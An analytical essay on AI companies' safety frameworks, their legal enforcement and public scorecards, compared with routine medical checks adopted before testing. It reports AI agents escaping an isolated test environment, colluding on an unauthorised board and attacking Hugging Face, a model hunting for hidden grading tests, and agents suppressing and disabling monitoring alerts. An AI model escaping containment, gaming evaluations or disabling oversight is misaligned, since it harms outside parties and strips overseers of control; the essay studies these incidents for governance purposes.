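Some commentators began with a negative view of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework and ended with a more favourable one. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and fallen behind, kept the pledge but used its exception, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They preferred the third option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot.

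That seems right about honesty, but a company that closes the gap between its policy and its practice by weakening the policy makes nobody safer. Version 3.0 also hasn't entirely removed the bad incentive. A finding that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress can still trigger a mandatory outside review, so the company had a reason to prefer a lower estimate in August, even if it made its estimate in good faith.

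In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. The pause weakens any claim that a developer cannot stop alone. However, a pause after a series of public incidents is easier to justify to investors than one based on a test result, and a short pause sets a developer back much less than an indefinite one.

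### OpenAI's clause on rivals and its unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

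These conditions are sensible for one company but work less well if every developer adopts them. Suppose three developers each promise to stay a little safer than their least careful rival. When one cuts its safeguards, the second and then the third can cut theirs most of the way down to that level. Each can truthfully say that it added little to a risk that already existed. The requirement to announce any change would at least let outsiders see this happening.

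In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the whole Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023, and because it wanted to build in safeguards earlier in development (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI said it was responding to more than the attack on Hugging Face. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

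OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, and it has kept using the old one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, while OpenAI was still assessing whether Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level. So a framework can change what a company does even when the company considers it out of date.

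In November OpenAI described newer practices that cover isolated environments during research and close monitoring of models that staff use. Its practice may therefore now be stricter than its formal framework. That is better than the gap Meyer and Rowan described, in which practice falls short of formal policy. But a company can drop a practice more quietly than a commitment, so outsiders still need the new document.

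It is also unclear who now does OpenAI's preparedness work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, reports that the biological and cyber work was transferred to other teams. Dividing the work among teams does not necessarily make the tests worse, but it can make it harder to tell who is responsible when one fails.

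OpenAI has moved closer to Anthropic's view that developers need common rules. Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed a series of shared capability thresholds, with every developer required to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. Common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind less careful competitors, but the proposal is not yet binding.

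### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) describes both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

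The disputed clause calls for safeguards against misalignment in models with High cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the clause as applying to every model at the High level. OpenAI read it as applying only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The two readings therefore differ only for a model that is good at cyberattacks but cannot work alone for long, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex.

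OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that needs constant direction has fewer chances to carry out a plan of its own, however skilled it is. But OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous, and it used the system card published with the model to explain what it had meant. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that, even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

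The Midas Project also challenged the facts, saying that OpenAI could not prove GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy because an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

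That admission matters more than the argument about grammar because, if OpenAI's reading is correct, the decision to leave out the safeguards depended on a proxy and its own staff's judgement. With Astra, the company later tightened security because it could not rule out the Critical level. Had it treated uncertainty about autonomy the same way in February, it might have needed the extra safeguards under either reading.

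Nobody outside OpenAI has settled the dispute. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Drafts of the 2025 framework could help show whether OpenAI meant to link the safeguards to autonomy but worded the clause badly, or narrowed the rule later because it had become inconvenient.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. From 11 to 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.

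OpenAI let METR investigate. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying more to learn how the evaluation would score them than to steal the answers. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol do something similar on a small scale, when the model looked for the hidden tests that would grade its work.

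An evaluation therefore directly caused the harm. This is a difficult problem for safety frameworks because a thorough test requires a developer to remove the usual safeguards and push the model to perform as well as it can. As tests become more realistic, the public's safety depends more on how well they are isolated from the outside world and on people monitoring them.

OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation, more control over agents and much more spending on ways to intervene quickly.

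It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, and the company says Astra took no part in the attack. By that account, the agents were running on models that the framework did not require to have safeguards during development.

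On that evidence, the incident looks at least partly like means-ends decoupling. OpenAI could have followed the main rules of its framework and still had the accident, because those rules focused on the moment of release. If it also broke internal rules on monitoring, as California alleges, then its practice also departed from its policy. Fixing the first problem would take a better framework, while fixing the second would take someone to enforce the existing one.

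State officials acted quickly. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California had opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

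### How law makes a company keep its own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

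SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their frameworks promise. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every six months and another promises to test them "when appropriate". If both wait a year, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project complained that the law requires so little, roughly that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. He was criticizing OpenAI for failing to do even that, but his description also shows how the law can reward vague promises. SB 53 limits this problem by listing subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the risks of using models inside the company.

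New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in design. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework, putting it into effect and giving it to the EU's AI Office. They must reassess the framework at least once a year and record in the assessment any times they failed to follow it, and why. The Code also names four risks that every signatory must address: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,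 radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that breach the Act's underlying duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 mainly addresses what Bromley and Powell call policy-practice decoupling, in which a company doesn't follow its own framework. The European Code gives more attention to whether the framework is adequate, so it also tries to address means-ends decoupling, in which a company follows its framework but the framework doesn't achieve its purpose.

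Companies can limit which of their commitments are legally enforceable by keeping a separate document for their legal duties, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. In its February complaint, the Midas Project assumed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was legally binding. Anyone making a similar complaint today would first have to show that the company had violated its compliance document or misled the public about the voluntary one. A decent reason to separate the two is that a company may want to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short. But readers may not realise that the voluntary document, which is better known, is harder to enforce.

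The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which NPR describes as nonbinding, creates no legal duty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, the government could complain but could not fine the company for breaking the Accord. An auditor might still help if companies follow through, as the ISO 14001 study suggests.

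### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under laws older and broader than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a company's public safety promises can become evidence against it even if no AI law requires them.

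The complaint contains allegations that no court has yet tested. California alleges that:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable;
- it missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems;
- it told the public that it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies;
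- agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access;
- OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

California also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran or how serious each case was. A company that watches its agents closely will also find more failures than one that doesn't.

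California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

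OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other groups prepared a suit against five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Private groups cannot enforce SB 53, which may be one reason these groups chose the unfair competition law.

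But the argument is no defense against the claim about misleading promises. If OpenAI told the public that it was constantly watching its agents when it was not, other companies' failings do not excuse that. The argument could also help the state, because a problem that every laboratory had identified is easier to call foreseeable. The court will have to compare OpenAI's promises with its internal records, which outsiders have not been able to do.

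The case may also lead other developers to conclude that it is safer to publish less, because California built part of its complaint from OpenAI's own reports. In one from October, the company revealed that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The state's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggests compulsory reporting as a partial remedy, so that a company gains nothing by staying silent.

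### What public scorecards can see

Courts are slow and hear only a few cases, so advocacy groups also publicly grade developers. The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute collects public documents, sends companies a survey, and asks a panel of independent experts to grade each company in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, the highest grade given, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies received a D or a D−.

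A panel working this way can see whether a company has published a framework, what it includes in its system cards, and whether it protects employees who report problems, but usually not whether staff followed the framework. OpenAI got its joint-highest grade seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. The grade may have been fair as a comparison of what companies published, but readers could not tell from it that OpenAI was leaving agents without monitoring that its own researchers thought important.

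*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, has the same limit. The researchers used only public evidence to score 16 companies on promises made to an earlier administration. Companies earned just over half of the available points on average, and 11 scored zero on the security of model weights. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security but had said nothing about it, and companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences in detail.

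Companies' grades have mostly risen, but it is hard to tell whether the index caused this. OpenAI went from a D+ in the first edition to a C and then a C+. Over the same year, the institute changed its indicators, and governments and customers were also asking for more information. Research on older ratings gives some reason for optimism. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel found in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies. They could check this against reported emissions, but AI scorecards have no equivalent measure, so a company might raise its grade by publishing another policy and changing nothing else.

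Specific accusations may work better than grades. When the Midas Project identified one clause and one model, OpenAI had to say how it read the clause, what evidence it had about the model's autonomy, and who had approved the decision. A company that gets a C+ doesn't have to answer such questions. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because the framework contained a definite rule and OpenAI had announced that the model was at the High level.

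## What happened in medicine when checks became routine before they were tested?

Doctors have been adopting checks on expert advice, without trials, for much longer than AI developers have. Most clinical guidelines are advisory, and their writers have often recommended a test simply because it seemed sensible. Medicine is a useful comparison because researchers later tested some of these checks on thousands of patients, counting complications and deaths.

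### Routine tests before cataract surgery

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens. Surgeons usually operate under local anaesthetic and send the patient home the same day. In the 1990s, American doctors commonly ordered an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and a set of blood tests before the operation. Most of these patients are old and many have other illnesses, so a test might reveal an undiagnosed problem.

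AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, estimated that the tests cost Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, $150 million a year. It noted that a doctor who thought a physical examination was enough might still order the tests because of a guideline, a hospital rule, or a belief that another doctor wanted the results. A team could therefore keep ordering tests that no member thought necessary.

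Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000), in *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, randomly assigned 19,557 operations at nine centres to proceed with or without the standard tests. All patients still had a physical examination and gave their medical history. The rate of medical problems on the day of surgery and in the week afterwards was the same in both groups, at 31.3 per 1,000 operations. The researchers found no benefit from testing in any subgroup by age, sex, race or state of health.

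Because the trial assigned tests at random, differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the result. With about 9,600 operations in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about five complications per 1,000, so the trial rules out a large benefit. It was too small to detect a very rare benefit, such as preventing one death in 20,000 operations. The result also doesn't show that doctors should skip tests for a patient who has symptoms. The tests may well have been reliable and may have found real illnesses, but ordering them for everyone did not make the surgery measurably safer.

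Two other trials had similar results. According to the *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology*, a review of all three trials, with 21,531 patients in total, found similar complication rates with and without testing, but costs were 2.5 times as high in the tested group. Most of those patients came from Schein's trial, so the review adds less confirmation than the number of trials suggests.

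Medical societies then advised against routine testing, but many doctors continued it. *Preoperative medical testing in Medicare patients undergoing cataract surgery* (Chen et al., 2015) examined the records of 440,857 patients who had the operation in 2011. In the month before surgery, 53% had at least one test, but that figure includes tests they would have had anyway. Spending on tests that month was 42% above the patients' normal level, so about 70% of it was for ordinary care. The extra tests cost only about $11 per patient, and extra office visits another $28.

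A patient's chance of being tested depended mainly on which ophthalmologist managed the evaluation, and more than a third of the ophthalmologists ordered tests for over three-quarters of their patients. Chen told KFF Health News that this suggested the testing continued out of habit (*Cataract Surgery Fast And Safe, But Many On Medicare Get Costly Pre-Testing*). She also pointed out that testing made more sense when cataract surgery took hours under general anaesthetic. Doctors kept ordering the tests after the operation became much safer for the rest of the body.

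Fear probably matters too. *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures* describes hospitals adopting routine tests as a "fail-safe", apparently because they believed more information would protect patients and reduce the risk of legal action.

### Continuous fetal monitoring

A baby that runs short of oxygen during labour can die or suffer brain damage, and its heartbeat may change first. A midwife or nurse can listen to the heartbeat at intervals. Continuous electronic fetal monitoring instead records it throughout labour, alongside the mother's contractions, so that staff can deliver the baby quickly if the tracing looks bad.

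*The Ethics of Teaching Physicians Electronic Fetal Monitoring*, a strongly critical article, reports that the Yale physician Edward Hon brought his electronic fetal monitor into clinical practice in the late 1960s and that randomised trials began only in 1976. It also alleges that Hon and his colleagues did not disclose their stake in the company making the machines. Use kept growing after the trials began, from 45% of pregnancies in American hospitals in 1980 to 85% later, according to The New Republic's *Most Common Childbirth Practice in U.S. Is Unnecessary & Dangerous*.

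The evidence on continuous fetal monitoring is mixed. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, pooled 13 trials with more than 37,000 women in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (2017). Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals. A risk ratio below 1 in the table means the outcome was less common with continuous monitoring.

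| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 | Moderate |
| Death during or shortly after labour | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 | Low |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 | Low |
| Caesarean birth | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 | Low |
| Birth with forceps or suction | 1.15 | 1.01 to 1.33 | Low |

Continuous monitoring halved the rate of seizures, but seizures were rare, at about one in 500 births. If the two groups were of similar size, monitoring prevented roughly one seizure for every 750 births. The increase in caesareans was much larger. If 100 women in 1,000 would have had a caesarean with intermittent listening, the ratio implies that about 163 would have had one with continuous monitoring. Caesareans carry risks for the mother, though the trials did not assess those risks.

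The trials do not settle whether monitoring saves babies' lives, although critics often say that it does not. The interval for deaths runs from a 41% reduction to a 23% increase. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* cites an earlier analysis that found 58% lower odds of death from lack of oxygen during labour, with an interval from 2% to 83%. But somebody had to judge the cause of each of those deaths, which leaves more room for error than counting all deaths. One trial from 1985, with almost 13,000 women, dominates the Cochrane review. Every woman in that trial had one-to-one care throughout labour, so monitoring might do more good, or more harm, on a ward where each nurse looks after several women.

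Monitoring also has problems as a measurement. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists acknowledges that experts often disagree about the same tracing, that one expert may read it differently on another day, and that false alarms are common. De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues report this in *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (2025), for which they spent 121 hours watching staff in an American maternity unit to find out why monitoring persists.

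The unit's written policy supported intermittent listening for healthy women, yet staff put most of them on continuous monitoring when they arrived. Staff cited lawsuits, but also their training, the way the unit organised its work, and what they thought patients wanted. One nursing director called it "the tradition". The study covers one hospital, and three of the five researchers are nurse-midwives, whose profession tends to favour intermittent listening. But the staff's explanations resemble those in WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, where a New York Times reporter attributes the continued use of monitoring to fear of lawsuits and to business and efficiency reasons.

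The legal problem is particularly hard to escape. In earlier work, De Vries and his colleagues found that courts usually side with common practice when it conflicts with good evidence. A doctor who follows the evidence can lose a malpractice case because other doctors don't follow it yet. Each hospital that adopts a check increases the legal risk for hospitals that haven't.

An obstetrician at the hospital made a better argument for continuous monitoring. She had watched a mother lose a baby after intermittent monitoring, and thought a woman could recover from an unwanted caesarean but not from losing a baby. If continuous monitoring prevents a few deaths, a reasonable parent might accept many extra operations. Parents can make that choice only if someone explains it to them, but most of the women in De Vries's earlier focus groups did not know that monitoring had any risks.

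Researchers have also tried to improve the check instead of using it less. In a trial with 47,062 women, they gave some staff a computer system to help read the tracings, but outcomes did not improve for mothers or babies.

### The surgical safety checklist

Surgical checklists began with better evidence. Under the World Health Organization's version, the operating team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation, and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

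*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports what happened when eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, introduced a surgical checklist. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

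The checklist may have helped partly by improving the timing of antibiotics. At one hospital, the share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But the study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals that year could have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities, though they thought a general trend was unlikely to produce so large a change in under a year, and they found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the result.

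Health systems adopted surgical checklists without waiting for a stronger study. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and in 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals.

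| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| How hospitals adopted it | Local leader, training, visits from researchers | Public reporting of use; no formal team training required |

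Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths rules out a fall of much more than 20%, and therefore one as large as the pilot's, but it does not rule out a smaller fall. If the observed drop were real, there would be six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which would easily justify a checklist that takes a few minutes.

Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, quotes an editorial by the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape, who doubted such figures. A hospital's report that staff completed a form is weak evidence that the surgeon stopped and listened. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell among patients whose checklists were fully completed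 and not among the others, but this may partly be because staff probably skip steps more often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

The Ontario result could therefore mean that the checklist does little, or that hospitals did not really use it. Urbach and colleagues could not tell which, and their study had the same before-and-after design as the pilot. They pointed out that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial, even though researchers could have assigned whole hospitals or departments at random.

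In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues had surgical departments in two Norwegian hospitals switch to the checklist in a random order, so that they could compare departments using it with departments still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This is good evidence that a checklist can work when staff learn to use it properly, but it does not show that a ministry can get the same benefit by requiring hospitals to report their usage.

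### How much medical advice has good evidence behind it?

These cases might be exceptions, but *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2009), by Tricoci, Allen and colleagues, covers a whole field. It counts American heart guidelines' own grades for the evidence behind their recommendations. Level A meant several randomised trials or a pooled analysis of them, while level C meant expert opinion, case studies or customary care. In a typical guideline, 11% of the recommendations had level A evidence and 48% had level C.

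Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues repeated the exercise for guidelines current in 2018 and found that only 8.5% of American recommendations had level A evidence, compared with 14% of European ones. The share could be low even as cardiologists learned more over those ten years, because guidelines increasingly answer narrow questions about particular kinds of patient, and nobody runs several trials for each question. Still, experts in heart disease, one of the most heavily studied areas of medicine, give most of their advice without the best kind of evidence.

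Advice based on weak evidence can still be right. For example, nobody needs a randomised trial to know that a surgeon should stop severe bleeding. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, examined how often established practices fail when tested, using ten years of articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It identified 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than, or worse than, what came before or a simpler alternative, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. One practice that failed was routinely using a catheter in the pulmonary artery to monitor very ill patients.

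The 40% figure describes the practices that were tested, not medicine as a whole. Researchers choose to test practices they doubt, and a leading journal is more likely to publish a surprising result. Suppose medicine had 1,000 established practices, and researchers tested the 100 most doubtful and overturned 40. The share of useless practices among all 1,000 would be under 6% if only 2% of the other 900 were useless, and 40% if the untested practices were as bad as the tested ones. We can't tell from the study which is closer to the truth. It does show that experts can agree on a practice for years and be wrong, and that this is not rare among the practices somebody thought worth testing.

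### What guideline panels do without evidence

Expert panels that write medical guidelines have to advise doctors even when there are no good trials. In *The Gold Standard* (2003), Stefan Timmermans and Marc Berg argue that evidence alone never determines what a guideline says. Panel members have to decide which studies matter and how far the results apply to ordinary patients. They fill the gaps from experience, and they negotiate, partly because doctors will ignore a guideline that doesn't fit the way they work. The resulting rule can therefore be more precise than the knowledge it is based on.

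For *Being "Evidence-Based" in the Absence of Evidence* (2013), Loes Knaapen observed guideline developers at work and found that they routinely had to deal with missing evidence. They still considered their guidelines evidence-based because they searched systematically, recorded what they had failed to find, and made it clear when a recommendation came from opinion. Readers could then see which advice a new trial might overturn. But the "evidence-based" label could also make a guess look more scientific than it is to readers who don't check what supports each recommendation.

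The most widely used method for labelling recommendations is GRADE, which Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues described in 2008. A panel using it first rates the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, according to how confident it is in the estimated effect. It then separately rates the recommendation as strong or weak, taking into account the size of the benefits and harms, the cost, and how much patients' preferences differ.

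Either of the two ratings can be high while the other is low. A panel might only weakly recommend a treatment that slightly prolongs life but causes constant nausea, even if the evidence for both effects is excellent, because patients will reasonably choose differently. It might strongly recommend a cheap, harmless treatment for an otherwise fatal disease even if the evidence is poor. Fetal monitoring shows why it is useful to keep the ratings separate. Cochrane rated the evidence on seizures as moderate, the highest rating in its review, but a doctor still has to weigh a rare benefit against a much more common operation.

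Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014) examined World Health Organization guidelines that used GRADE and found that more than half of the strong recommendations were based on low or very low quality evidence. Some of these were probably justified, since GRADE allows exceptions for emergencies and similar cases. But a strong recommendation discourages the trial that would test it, because doctors may think it unethical to withhold something that experts strongly advise.

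### Getting rid of a check

In 2012 the American Board of Internal Medicine's foundation launched Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. The societies choose the items themselves, which makes the lists harder for their members to dismiss as cost-cutting by insurers. *Limited Utility of Routine Tests Prior to Ophthalmologic Surgery* notes that the American Society of Anesthesiologists used the campaign to advise against routine testing before low-risk operations.

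The early results were modest. Rosenberg, Agiro and colleagues (2015) used insurance claims up to 2013 to track seven of the campaign's recommendations. Use of two services fell slightly. For example, the share of patients with an uncomplicated headache who had a scan went from 14.9% to 13.4%. Use of two others rose, and use of the remaining three barely changed. The study covered only about the first year of the campaign. It also had no comparison group, so even the small declines may have had other causes.

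Low-value testing before cataract surgery continued even after a longer wait. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* examined 69,070 operations in the US health system for military veterans and found that patients still had at least one low-value test before almost half of them. Doctors in that system receive salaries rather than a fee for each test, so money cannot fully explain the testing.

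Official rules can also keep a check in place. Until late 2019, Medicare required a medical history and physical examination within 30 days before any operation at an outpatient surgery centre. It then left the decision to the centre and the surgeon, so the check would end only where someone decided to stop it. According to *Routine preoperative assessment for cataract surgery is a source of frustration*, it was unclear whether the change had any effect.

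A public hospital in Los Angeles got much further by changing its own procedures. A nurse trained in quality improvement worked with the heads of anaesthesia and eye surgery to write new instructions for cataract patients and teach them to staff (Mafi, Godoy-Travieso et al., 2019). The share of patients sent for a medical visit before surgery fell from 93% to 24%, while at a similar hospital nearby it stayed at almost 90%. Because of the training, the project cost the hospital money in its first year, but the researchers expected it to save money within three. They estimated that a hospital paid per service would have lost income by doing the same.

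## Are unvalidated AI safety evaluations becoming entrenched?

Doctors kept ordering routine tests before cataract surgery for years after a large trial found no benefit. An AI safety evaluation would be similarly entrenched if developers kept using it after good evidence appeared against it, outsiders treated dropping it as a lapse whatever its merits, and other rules or contracts depended on it, so that dropping it meant rewriting them too.

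The general practice of testing models before release may become entrenched even if no particular test does. Developers could replace all their tests every year and still find the practice impossible to abandon. That would be good if the tests were informative, but bad if the practice reassured people regardless of what the tests could detect.

### Reasons to expect entrenchment

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through British public life much faster than evidence that it worked. Auditors often can't observe the quality of a hospital's care or a university's teaching, so they check whether the organisation has a system for managing quality. The organisation then builds a system that auditors can check. In Power's account, this often reassures the public more than it informs them. He also noticed that scandals seldom discredit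 auditing, because people blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits.

Something similar happened in AI in 2026, when the largest developers promised embedded evaluators and outside auditors within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. If Power is right, people would have asked for more checking whether or not it was the right response, though it may well have been.

Power's argument is mostly an interpretation of how auditing grew, and he did not compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. The experiment in Gujarat, where better rules for auditors led factories to pollute less, shows that audits can do more than reassure people. Power's book is a reason to look for the problem in AI, but it does not show that the problem exists there.

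A measure can stay in use even if most of the people it measures don't believe in it. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed staff at American law schools to study how schools responded to a magazine's annual rankings. Many deans thought the rankings were a poor measure of a school but could not ignore them because applicants and employers used them. Schools had spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some had moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes whose scores the magazine didn't count, or given their own graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate.

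SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, provides a small example from AI. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a score of 80.8%, and 81.4% with a prompt telling the model to use its tools, ideally more than 100 times. Trying different prompts is a legitimate part of elicitation, but later that month OpenAI published evidence that score differences at this level meant very little.

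### Signs of entrenchment in AI

Developers keep reporting results from tests that no longer provide much information. The Virology Capabilities Test asks questions about laboratory virology, many of which include images. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.58. It had also updated the software that runs the test, which lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't think these differences are meaningful, which is reasonable, but it means the test can no longer rank the company's best models, all of which scored far above the threshold.

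The same card includes a bias test from 2021. One of its questions introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks which of them was forgetful, without giving enough information to answer. Mythos 5.1 correctly declined to guess on 100% of such questions, as Opus 5 had. A test of good behaviour like this one is still worth keeping after models reach the top score, because a drop to 80% in the next model would alert Anthropic to a relapse. A test of dangerous ability is less useful at that point, because another high score only confirms what the developer already knew.

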